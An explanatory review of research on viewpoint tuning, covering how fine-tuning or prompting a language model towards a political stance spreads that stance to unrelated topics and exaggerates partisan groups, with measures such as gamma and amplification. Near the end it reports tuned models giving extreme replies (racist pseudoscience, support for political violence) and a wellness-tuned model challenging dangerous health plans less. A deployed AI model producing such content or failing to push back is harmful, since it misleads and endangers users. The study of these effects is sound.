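# How tuning a language model for a viewpoint produces exaggerated outputs

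## What viewpoint tuning is and what counts as a caricature

Viewpoint tuning means training a finished language model further so that it expresses a particular ideology, set of values or manner of speaking. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. Afterwards the model's answers also leaned further right on holidays and food, which the training examples had not covered.

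The training behind that result may have produced a reasonable guess about the other opinions of people who write such economics, or it may have produced a caricature of them. Distinguishing the two requires some terms, many of which concern what the model is compared with.

### Three ways to tune a model

A language model uses numbers called weights to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a small set of examples or rewards. The model before fine-tuning is called the starting model. Suppose a tenants' charity wants a chatbot that supports a yearly cap on rent rises. It could make one in three ways.

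The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The charity writes perhaps a few hundred pairs, each with a question x and the answer y it would like, and training adjusts the weights to raise log p(y | x), the log-probability of that answer, token by token. The objective covers the whole answer and doesn't separate the support for a cap from the indignant tone or the sociological vocabulary around it, so all of these become more probable together. Graham and colleagues used this method, with 50 to 200 examples per model and four passes through them.

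The charity can instead collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark one answer in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected. Training then widens the gap log p(preferred | x) − log p(rejected | x). Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, uses the amount by which this gap exceeds the same gap in the starting model. Features that the two answers share largely cancel out, so training mostly acts on their differences, and the choice of rejected answer matters as much as the choice of preferred one. If the charity always prefers a fiery defence of the cap to a lukewarm one, it trains the model to write fierier answers.

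Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model generates its own, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a person, a separate model fitted to people's past judgements, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). Trainers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, most often the starting model. No example shows the model when an answer is pro-cap enough, so how pro-cap it becomes depends on the balance between the reward and the penalty.

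Prompting does not change the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, such as an instruction to support rent caps. Few-shot prompting puts a few example answers in the model's input for it to imitate. Removing the text restores the starting model. A fine-tuned model has no such text to remove or inspect, and it uses the altered weights whether the user asks about rent or a recipe. An operator can also write limits into a prompt, such as "only on housing", whereas training examples can at best imply them.

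### Spread and strength

The scope of a tuning is the range of topics and situations in which the trainer wants the new behaviour to appear. The charity's scope is housing. Suppose it wants the model to mildly support the cap on that topic and to answer as it did before on all others.

One version of the chatbot does exactly this. A second stays noncommittal on rent, so the training has failed on its intended topic, but its answers about policing have moved to the left. A third answers questions about policing as it did before, but it calls for abolishing private landlords, which is not the moderate position the charity wanted. The intended shift, the spread to other topics and the excessive strength have each occurred alone.

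Graham and colleagues observed something close to a chatbot that changes on every topic except its own, though they used prompting rather than tuning. They gave GPT-4.1 five example answers in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music. The political lean of its answers about music did not change, but its answers about criminal justice moved clearly to the left.

Breadth is the range of topics absent from training on which the tuned model differs from the starting model. Exaggeration is how far an output overshoots some reference. A model that has become slightly more left-wing about everything has great breadth but may have no exaggeration. The chatbot that produces tirades against landlords but is otherwise unchanged is an example of strong exaggeration with little breadth. "Overgeneralisation" covers tuned behaviour that exceeds its intended scope, strength or both.

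### Caricature

A caricature is more specific than an extreme output. The standard definition comes from the study of drawn faces. Perkins (1975), in *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, defined a caricature as a symbol that "exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms".

A drawing exaggerates a feature when it shows the feature further from the norm than it really is, in the same direction. An artist can therefore exaggerate a weak chin by drawing it even weaker. A norm helps tell people apart when some people fall on each side of it. If a cartoonist lengthens every nose in a picture, all the noses are exaggerated, but this doesn't help viewers tell people apart.

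A caricature exaggerates real features of its subject. A child's drawing of a monster labelled "teacher" is not a caricature, because it shows none of the teacher's real features. A faithful portrait is not one either, because it shows what distinguishes its subject from other people without overstating anything. The same applies to a chatbot tuned towards conservatism. If it praises central planning, the tuning has gone wrong, but the result is not a caricature of a conservative. If it favours lower taxes, it is recognisably conservative and accurate. It becomes a caricature when its position on tax goes well beyond what conservatives hold, or when it brings up tax in answer to a question about gardening.

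*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) applied this definition to language models. It studied simulations, in which a prompt assigns the model a persona whose opinions, knowledge and tone its answers should reflect. GPT-4 wrote about computers when its persona was simply "a person" discussing computers and electronics, but about identity and activism when the persona was a nonbinary person. The paper counts a simulation as a caricature to the degree that it exaggerates the traits emblematic of the persona at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. A detectable difference is not enough, the paper states, because demographic groups do differ in their opinions on some topics. Its metric compares the simulation with the same model's outputs when the persona or the topic is left out. A high score therefore shows that the persona has crowded out the topic, but not how real members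 of the group would have answered.

Perkins restricted his definition of caricature to individuals and warned that replacing "individual" with "class" does not give an adequate definition for groups. A person's nose has one length, but the members of a political party hold different views on tax. A model could match the party's average on every question and still misrepresent the party by giving every simulated member that average answer. Anyone who says a model caricatures conservatives should specify whether its answers are more extreme than the typical conservative's or erase the differences among conservatives.

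### Exaggerated compared with what?

On Perkins's account, how a subject is caricatured depends on the population it is compared with, just as whether Gulliver is a giant depends on which country he is in. A claim that a tuned model exaggerates is likewise incomplete without a stated reference. Research on the subject uses four references: the starting model, the few-shot prompted model, real people's answers, and the trainer's written intention. The same model can count as exaggerated against one of these and not against another.

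Graham and colleagues tested their economics models on 25 questions that they had kept out of the training data. An LLM judge scored the political lean of the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

| Model | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Few-shot prompted model | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Starting model with a persona description | 0.19 | 0.67 |

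Both fine-tuned models moved far from the starting model but hardly overshot the few-shot prompted model on this topic. The last row comes from a system prompt describing an economist of the relevant school, the same description Graham and colleagues used to generate the training answers. Compared with that row, the right-leaning model falls short by 0.12 and the left-leaning model overshoots by 0.13. With only 25 questions, the intervals are wide (0.24 to 0.40 for the right-leaning fine-tuned model), but the references differ by more than the noise.

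Comparing a tuned model with its starting model is easiest, but it shows only whether something changed. The starting model is also not neutral. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, and only Grok's did not. A rightward shift from one of those four models may therefore be a move towards the middle.

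The few-shot prompted model shows roughly how the starting model responds to the examples without fine-tuning. Amplification is the extra distance that fine-tuning adds. Graham and colleagues tried to keep this comparison fair by telling the prompted model to hold the same perspective on all topics, which favours prompting. But the prompt contained five examples and the training set contained 200, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data rather than the change in the weights. They tested only imitation, so their amplification figures don't cover training on preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

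Comparing a model's answers with those of real people comes closest to testing for what readers usually mean by caricature. Graham and colleagues gave their models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and scored how closely the answers matched those of each party's supporters, with 1 as a perfect match. Right-leaning economics training raised the match with Republicans from 0.662 to 0.703 and left the match with Democrats at 0.71. The model therefore did not overshoot Republicans on these questions, and remained about as close to one party as to the other. Left-leaning training lowered the match with Republicans to 0.628 and the match with Democrats from 0.709 to 0.701. An overshoot would move the model away from both parties in this way, but a drop of 0.008 is too small to establish one. The score is also limited because a better match can occur without a change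 in political leaning, as when economics training with balanced answers brought the model closer to both parties.

Only the trainer's written intention can settle what lies within scope. The stated goal of the economics experiment was to adapt only style, structure and subject knowledge, so any political shift on food, however small, was a failure by that standard. Written intentions are usually much vaguer about how strongly a model should express a viewpoint. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have since tuned their models against their own neutrality tests. Stray and colleagues object that these tests are proprietary and don't rigorously define words such as "balance" and "bias". They propose a definition precise enough to measure how far a model falls short of it. Among the answers where one side's approval cannot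 rise without the other side's falling, the neutral answer is the one with the most equal approval from both sides.

### When spread is a correct inference

In real populations, opinions on different issues are correlated. For example, people who want lower taxes are more likely than average to want longer prison sentences, and a model that learns this link has learned something true. Suppose that views on tax and sentencing correlate at 0.2 (an invented figure). If the relation is roughly linear, people who are one standard deviation to the right of average on tax will be, on average, 0.2 standard deviations to the right on sentencing. A model that training has moved one standard deviation to the right on tax should therefore also move 0.2 standard deviations to the right on sentencing. If it moves 0.6, the error is the extra 0.4.

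The size of the true correlation depends on whose opinions are counted. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that most citizens form their views issue by issue and that ideological consistency is concentrated among the politically engaged. Two hundred paragraphs of academic economics plausibly suggest a politically engaged author, for whom stronger correlations between opinions would be accurate. But a correct inference can still be unwanted. The tenants' charity asked for a view on rent, and it gains nothing from a chatbot that accurately predicts what supporters of rent caps think about prisons.

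Bang and colleagues gave three families of models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer in their place. Across three American surveys, the simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real respondents' answers, while two separate human samples differed from each other by at most 8 percent. The models had been prompted but not tuned for a viewpoint, so the excess correlation was already present in the models that a trainer would start from.

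## How prompted models already exaggerate political groups

A language model associates words such as "Republican" and "socialist" with opinions, topics and a tone before anyone tunes it for a viewpoint. If those associations are exaggerated, a trainer who tunes the model towards conservatism can end up with a caricature even when the training examples are moderate. Bang and colleagues measured excess correlations, which are one sign of this exaggeration. A theory of human stereotypes predicts which traits should be exaggerated most.

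### Distinctive traits and common traits

According to a familiar stereotype, people in Florida are elderly. Only about 17 percent of them are, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But the over-65s are the bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a mathematical model around such cases. It rests on the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judgement that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described: people give too much weight to the traits that set a group apart. A trait a is representative of a group when this ratio is high:

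P(a | group) / P(a | other group)

The ratio can be high even when the trait is rare in the group. Only 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, but that is a larger share than elsewhere.

In one version of the model, people multiply each trait's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, and then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. With θ = 0 they see the group accurately. Here is an invented example with θ = 1:

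| Position on income tax | Party A | Party B | Ratio A/B | Party A as stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | 35% | 49% | 0.71 | 20.5% |
| Cut it modestly | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 59% |
| Abolish it | 5% | 1% | 5 | 20.5% |

One in twenty supporters of party A wants to abolish the tax, but in the stereotype it is one in five. The most common position hardly changes. The stereotype is partly accurate, because wanting to abolish the tax really is more common in party A than in party B. When the ratio of the higher group's share to the lower group's share rises steadily along a scale, this model of stereotyping predicts that people will overestimate the higher group's mean and underestimate the lower group's. The groups then seem further apart than they are.

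The comparison group has the same role here as the norm in Perkins's definition of caricature. If 10 percent of some party C wanted to abolish the tax, abolition would drop out of the stereotype of party A when A is compared with C. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by showing participants a set of everyday objects beside a comparison set. When they changed only the comparison set, participants' estimates of the original set shifted towards whatever had become distinctive about it. In two surveys of Americans' beliefs about Democrats and Republicans, respondents exaggerated the true differences, and how much they exaggerated depended on how representative the positions were. The evidence on other groups is mixed, and many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate.

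A language model could learn the same distortion from text. People who write about a party presumably focus on what sets it apart, and they have stereotypes of their own. But measuring exaggeration in a model's answers doesn't establish that it came from the text.

### Guessing where the parties stand

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to language models. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, asks people to place themselves and each party on scales, such as one from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance). Jeoung and colleagues used ten of these questions, nine with seven points and one with four. They treated the self-placements of Republicans and Democrats as the truth and people's placements of the parties as human guesses. Six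 models then placed the parties too, 20 times each.

On health insurance, real Republicans averaged 4.9 and real Democrats 3.1. Human guessers put the parties at 5.13 and 2.88, while GPT-3.5 put them at 6.9 and 2.3.

To summarise such errors, Jeoung and colleagues used an equation from Bordalo's work, where E stands for a mean, R for Republicans and D for Democrats:

E_predicted(R) = (1 + γ)E(R) − γE(D)

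The predicted Republican mean is the true Republican mean plus γ times the true gap between the parties. The prediction is accurate when γ is zero and exaggerated when γ is positive. Suppose the true means are 4.8 for Republicans and 3.2 for Democrats, a gap of 1.6. With the human guessers' average γ of 0.44, the prediction is 4.8 + 0.44 × 1.6 = 5.50. With GPT-4's average of 0.89, it is 6.22.

The second questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The real answers came from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats, and there were no human guesses to compare with. The table gives the mean γ, with its standard deviation in brackets.

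| Who guessed | Election questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| Human respondents | 0.44 (1.16) | – |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers describe older models. Llama 3 8B is the exception to the general pattern, because on the moral questions it tended to portray Republicans as less concerned with authority, loyalty and purity than they report being.

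The standard deviations are large partly because γ divides the error by the true gap between the parties. On women's rights, the parties' means were only 0.27 apart, so when human guessers placed Republicans 0.91 too high, an ordinary mistake on a seven-point scale, γ was above 3. That question accounts for most of the human average. The median γ over the ten questions is 0.12 for the human guessers and 0.73 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 still exaggerates more, but the averages of 0.44 and 0.89 don't describe a typical question well.

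On defence spending, the answer most distinctive of Republicans is 6, but their most common answer is 4. Four of the models overshot the Republican mean on this question by 0.31 to 2.01 points. On the liberal–conservative scale, 6 is both the most distinctive and the most common answer, and the same models ranged from 0.11 points below the mean to 0.89 above it. This is the pattern that the theory of representativeness predicts, although it comes from only two of the ten questions.

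The design has two weaknesses that make the models look worse. First, the question asks about "the Republican Party", but the answers are compared with what individual Republicans say about themselves. If the party's leaders are further right than its voters, an accurate answer about the party counts as an exaggeration. The human guessers answered the same question, so they are a fairer reference on this point. Second, the survey file pools answers from several decades. The human guessers described the parties of their own day, but a model may describe today's parties, which are further apart than they were in the 1970s.

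### Tests on newer models

Bang and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing simulated respondents with the real people they stood in for. They tested GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, which were current in late 2026. The gap between simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Within each party, the spread of simulated opinion was 41 to 91 percent of the real spread.

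GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one call at a low reasoning setting, while the other two models answered each question separately. Answering the questions together makes it easier to produce a consistent partisan, so the model itself may not be the cause of the more extreme results.

If a model overshoots for both parties by γ times the true gap, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ. By this rough conversion, the gaps that Bang and colleagues found correspond to a γ of about 0.2 to 0.6, below the averages of most of the older models. Newer models still exaggerate, but this comparison doesn't show that they exaggerate less, because answering as a particular Republican is a different task from placing the Republican Party.

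A group can also look more partisan without holding more extreme views on average, if its members answer more alike. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, measured a "hostility gap", which is how much better partisans rate their own side on traits such as morality and intelligence than their opponents rate it. In one method they tested, language models play experts, such as a psychologist, and write an analysis of a persona's life story, which GPT-4o uses to predict the persona's answers. This method produced hostility gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 points for the two parties, smaller than the human gaps of 1.63 and 1.61. But the simulated partisans' answers varied far less than those of real ones, and the usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, divides the gap by the spread of the answers. By that measure the method overstated partisan bias by more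 than 50 percent, with values of 3.63 and 3.76 against 2.21 and 2.26 for people.

Simple demographic prompts produced the opposite error in the same study. Kang and colleagues gave lists of a respondent's characteristics to base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Qwen2.5 72B produced a hostility gap of 0.09, so its simulated partisans barely distinguished between the parties. Since GPT-4o is a trained assistant, the contrast might come from assistant training, the method, or both.

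Jeoung and colleagues better isolated the effect of chat training with a small comparison of Llama 2 70B's base and chat versions. The two versions gave the same answer in 40 percent of cases. Where they differed, the base model tended to exaggerate less, mostly about Republicans. Some of an assistant's exaggeration may therefore come from its chat training.

In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (October 2026) built 100 personas from survey respondents and had models choose each persona's friends from among the others. They then compared the share of Democrats and Republicans among the chosen friends with what the respondents had reported about their own friends and family, using a five-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B separated the parties too sharply. Llama 3.1 70B gave personas too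 many contacts in their own party and too few in the other, each by more than one point. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mainly gave all personas, including Republicans, too few Republican contacts.

All five models are older open models. The benchmark is also imperfect because it includes relatives, whom people don't choose. A model that correctly predicted whom a Republican would befriend could still miss a Democratic brother-in-law. That would explain some of the excess separation, but not why Republicans have too few other Republicans around them.

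Newer commercial models also differ in the errors they make. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave 326 partisan personas briefing material and compared the resulting shifts in attitude with those of people. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction on questions about the opposing party and too far on questions about their own. Gemini's personas came close to people on the opposing party but moved in the wrong direction on their own. The paper attributes GPT-5.1's errors to a stereotype of hostility towards opponents and Gemini's to a stereotype of favouritism towards one's own side. This may be right, but the explanation is hard to refute because it assigns each model whichever stereotype fits its errors.

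Much of the excess consistency may depend on naming the party. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to answer as an American voter, a member of Congress or a Supreme Court justice, without specifying a party. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Most models were about as inconsistent as the median voter. The measures differ from those of Bang and colleagues, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions with and without a party label.

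### Telling a model not to stereotype

People can often correct a judgement once they learn that it relied on a heuristic. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts based on this idea. The first explained the representativeness heuristic before the question, the second asked the model for reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked it to revise.

They scored the results with a quantity called κ. To calculate it, they took the answer most distinctive of Republicans in the model's output and divided that answer's ratio by the share of real Republicans who give it. A high κ is supposed to indicate that the model relies on a distinctive answer that few real Republicans choose. Real respondents' answers score 17.76 on the election questions.

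GPT-4's κ on the election questions fell from 114.72 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt. On the moral questions, it fell from 157.41 to 18.48 with the revision prompt and to between 47 and 49 with the others. Qwen2.5 72B's κ on the election questions changed little, from 10.98 to about 10 with every prompt. Llama 3 8B's κ on those questions worsened from 10.84 to 16.89 when it was given the explanation first.

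The large improvements may be partly an artefact of counting. Jeoung and colleagues add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that gives an answer for Republicans in all 20 runs, and never for Democrats, gets a ratio of 21 to 1. In five runs the same behaviour would give 6 to 1, which is 3.5 times smaller. GPT-4's κ fell by this factor on four questions after the explanation: legal rights, the liberal–conservative scale, government services and health insurance. The published values would look the same if GPT-4 had repeated its original answers in fewer runs, so they are weak evidence that the prompt changed anything.

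Bang and colleagues ran a stricter test by checking whether a simulated person gives the same answer twice. They told models that real people often hold mixed views and don't follow a single party line. On Qwen3.8-27B, this instruction brought the correlations between unrelated issues close to the human level, after adjustment to match each party's published survey totals. But repeated answers were only 44 percent as consistent as those of real people. When they made the answers consistent, the correlations rose to 1.59 times the human level. The instruction had mostly added noise, which weakens every correlation without producing simulated people who hold stable mixed views.

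Higher sampling temperature (more randomness in the choice of each token) and invented life stories had similar drawbacks. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides on an issue in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.1 percent for real respondents after ten days.

Writing the disagreements into each profile worked better. For example, one simulated Republican might be noticeably more liberal than other Republicans on climate but about the same on taxes. Bang and colleagues drew these deviations at random, made them more frequent for people with little interest in politics, and then adjusted the answers to match published survey totals. When repeated answers were 90 percent as consistent as people's, the error in Qwen's correlations on one survey was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. On GPT-6.1-Sol,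 the advantage depended on which survey totals they used for the adjustment. The prompt must also name every issue, because a stated deviation on climate does not carry over to issues the prompt leaves out.

### What a trainer starts from

The party associations that prompts bring out also have a measurable counterpart inside at least one model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the intermediate values that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct computed as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Along a single direction in those values, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. Strengthening or removing this component while the model was writing shifted its output systematically. Politicians are more consistently partisan than voters, so a model that relied on this direction to imitate ordinary Republicans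 could easily make them sound too partisan.

If newer models do exaggerate less, tuning them should have different results. A trainer might tune two models on the same moderate essays about tax, one starting with a γ of 0.9 for conservatives and the other with a γ of zero. Both might then answer questions on crime and immigration as a conservative would, since views on those issues are correlated with views on tax. But we would expect only the high-γ model to overshoot real conservatives on those questions because of what it already associated with them. If the model with a γ of zero also overshot, the training would have to be the cause. A trainer can find out which case applies by comparing the starting model with real conservatives before tuning.

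## How narrow opinionated data shifts answers on unrelated topics

Fine-tuning a model on opinions about one topic usually changes its answers on other topics. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration. It used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which are now several generations old, so its effect sizes are not a reliable guide to current models. Researchers have since found that training on business advice or on opinions about country music has a similar effect on unrelated topics. They have also found several results that don't fit the idea that the model becomes a partisan.

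### From one political topic to another

Chen and colleagues built the IdeoINST dataset from about 6,000 requests for an opinion on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote the requests, using Pew survey questions as examples, and answered each one twice, once from the left and once from the right. For each experiment, they fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 answers that covered one topic from one side. They removed any training request that also touched on another of the six topics.

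GPT-4 then labelled each of the tuned model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and each topic's score was the average label. Before tuning, GPT-3.5 scored −0.52 on science. After training on right-leaning answers about race, it scored 0.34, a shift of 0.86. The same training moved Llama 2 7B by only 0.16 on science.

For GPT-3.5, the training topic made little difference to how far its answers shifted. Training on right-leaning answers about the economy moved its economy score by 1.72, and training on any of the other five topics moved that score by 1.40 to 1.62. Data about crime and guns shifted its science answers slightly more than data about science did (1.02 against 0.94). Llama 2 7B shifted less evenly. Right-leaning answers about immigration moved it 0.64 to the right on race but 0.20 to the left on crime and guns.

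These scores measure how often a model's answers lean right, not how far they lean. A model whose answers are all conservative scores 1 whether they are mild or extreme, so the experiment measured how broadly answers shifted but not whether they became exaggerated. The scale also makes leftward training look weak. GPT-3.5 started at −0.82 on race, so it could move at most 0.18 further left, and left-leaning training on race moved it 0.15.

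GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the results, so the tuned models might have learned phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan rather than partisan positions. Chen and colleagues checked this with the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public test with its own scoring method, and the models again moved in the direction of their training. Small amounts of data were often enough to shift answers. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama 2 7B from neutral to about −0.7 on immigration, although a hundred right-leaning ones barely moved it. A thousand partisan answers still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed them into 52,000 generic ones.

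*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same spread after tuning the newer Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning IdeoINST answers. Both studies used data that GPT-4 had been asked to write as "left" or "right", so the examples reflected how GPT-4 portrays partisans. Jeoung and colleagues found that GPT-4 exaggerated the gap between the parties, and some of that exaggeration may have entered the training data.

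### From economics, music and office advice to politics

Graham and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on narrow material, such as a company's own business advice, could unexpectedly change a model's politics. They added several datasets to the academic economics answers described earlier. In one, a country music fan answers casual questions about songs and artists. Others contain practical finance advice, guidance for human-resources departments, and answers about food safety.

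The test questions came from other subjects. Graham and colleagues wrote 500 of them, some obviously political, such as those about criminal justice, and some much less so, such as those about technology habits. As the LLM judge, GPT-4.1 used the same scale as before, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p and an ideological dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, starting model)

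where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers averaged Δ over the questions in each category and counted the category towards breadth if the average differed reliably from zero.

| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Examples | Mean shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Academic economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Academic economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
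| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Human-resources advice | 50 | +0.15 |

In a rerun with five answers per question, both academic economics models shifted in the expected direction in all ten main categories, including health, education and history before 1900. The right-leaning model moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers to a control set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely moved, so the training had not pushed every answer one way.

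The human-resources data shifted answers about 90 percent as much as the left-leaning economics data did, with a quarter as many examples. Its sample answers take clear positions, although Graham and colleagues describe its political slant as incidental. One urges caution about calling staff back to the office because of the burden on carers and disabled employees. Another treats using a colleague's chosen pronouns as a basic requirement of respect. Someone who read fifty such answers could guess the author's politics. The finance advice is a better test of incidental slant because it covers topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, and it still shifted answers about three-quarters as much as the academic economics data did.

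The country-music data had 100 short answers, and the models trained on it saw roughly a tenth as much text as the economics models. Their average shift over the ten main categories was still −0.22, slightly larger than the shift for right-leaning economics. A matching set of answers from a fan of indie and hip-hop produced a shift of +0.15.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the shift shrank as questions became less related to the training topic, though it still affected a separate task that tested for gender bias. In the music results, the shift probably depended more on how much room a question left for a political answer than on how close its topic was to music. The country-music model moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice and only 0.06 on food and drink, even though taste in music is presumably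 closer to taste in food than to views on prison sentences.

The same study trained models on invented documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts. This changed the attitudes the models expressed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or on separate tasks. Training on opinions in conversations may therefore affect a wider range of answers than training on claims presented as facts in documents, perhaps because opinions give more evidence about the person expressing them.

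Graham and colleagues repeated their experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, and found shifts of only −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. They trained it with a different method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, so the smaller shifts may come from the method, the model, or both. Training for longer and adding more adjustable weights each increased the shift.

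In a version without a judge, the model picked between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 23 percent of the time after right-leaning economics training and 84 percent after left-leaning training. This gap looks larger than the judged ones partly because there was no middle option, so a model with a slight preference can pick the same side nearly every time.

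### How much of the shift comes from tone

A dry academic or chatty tone can itself convey information about a speaker. To separate tone from content, Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the style of a typical chatbot while keeping the questions and arguments. The average shift over the ten main categories shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning model and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning one.

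The researchers also trained a control model on economics answers that set out considerations on both sides. This model moved 0.05 to the right on average in the academic version, but by less than 0.02 in the chatbot version. The academic voice itself therefore seems to have pushed answers slightly to the right, whatever position the text took on economics.

The food-safety experiment tested tone more directly. Two models trained on accurate answers, one in a scientific style and the other in the voice of a wellness magazine. The judge now scored answers from rigorously scientific (0) to credulous (1). The wellness voice raised the score by 0.49 on health and by 0.55 on architecture and design. The wellness-voice model also challenged users less when they described dangerous health beliefs or plans. On a scale where 1 means full pushback, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A third model, trained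 on pseudoscientific answers, scored 0.10.

The wellness model's score also rose by 0.27 on the questions about hobbies and games, where there is little to be credulous about, and the scientific model's score fell by the same amount. The judge was probably reacting to the style of the answers as well as their claims, so some of the rise on health and architecture may also reflect style. The drop in pushback is stronger evidence that the substance of the answers changed.

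### Extreme answers

An average shift of a fifth of the scale could come from many slightly changed answers or from a few extreme ones. Graham and colleagues looked for extreme answers with two sets of 85 prompts, one aimed at hard-right views and one at hard-left views. They had GPT-4.1 score how extreme the replies were, from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring replies included racist pseudoscience and support for political violence.

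Many of these prompts invite an extreme reply, for instance by asking the model to argue for a bigoted claim. Eight others only ask what the model thinks about a group or topic, such as immigrants or women in leadership. Each model answered each of these eight questions 20 times, and the last column gives the share of those answers that the judge labelled extreme.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
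|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right, academic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, right, chatbot style | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Economics, balanced, academic | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, left, academic | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Economics, left, chatbot style | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Country-music fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Accurate food safety | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
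| Food pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

A rise from zero to 28 percent is a serious change for a model trained on academic economics, but the 28 percent is an average over only eight questions. The rate was 70 percent on one question and zero on two others, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from 7 to 48 percent. The average also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such an answer, because few people ask a finance assistant what it thinks of an ethnic group.

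Left-leaning training seems almost harmless in the last column, possibly because of the choice of questions. Seven of the eight are about ethnic groups, immigrants, gender or sexuality, where extreme answers usually come from the right, and the eighth is about white people. None is about landlords or billionaires, and some of the left-leaning models gave harshly worded answers when other prompts raised those subjects.

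Tone affected the rate of extreme answers more than it affected the average shift. A model trained on right-leaning economics in an academic voice gave extreme answers to 28 percent of the open questions, while one trained on the same arguments in a chatbot voice did so for 2 percent. The chatbot voice didn't lower the rate for every dataset. When the training data was the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover, the rate was 7 percent with the original voice and 12 percent with the chatbot voice.

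### What a few examples in the prompt can reproduce

Comparing these shifts with the ones that few-shot prompting produces gives the amplification:

amplification = Δ(fine-tuned model) − Δ(few-shot prompted model)

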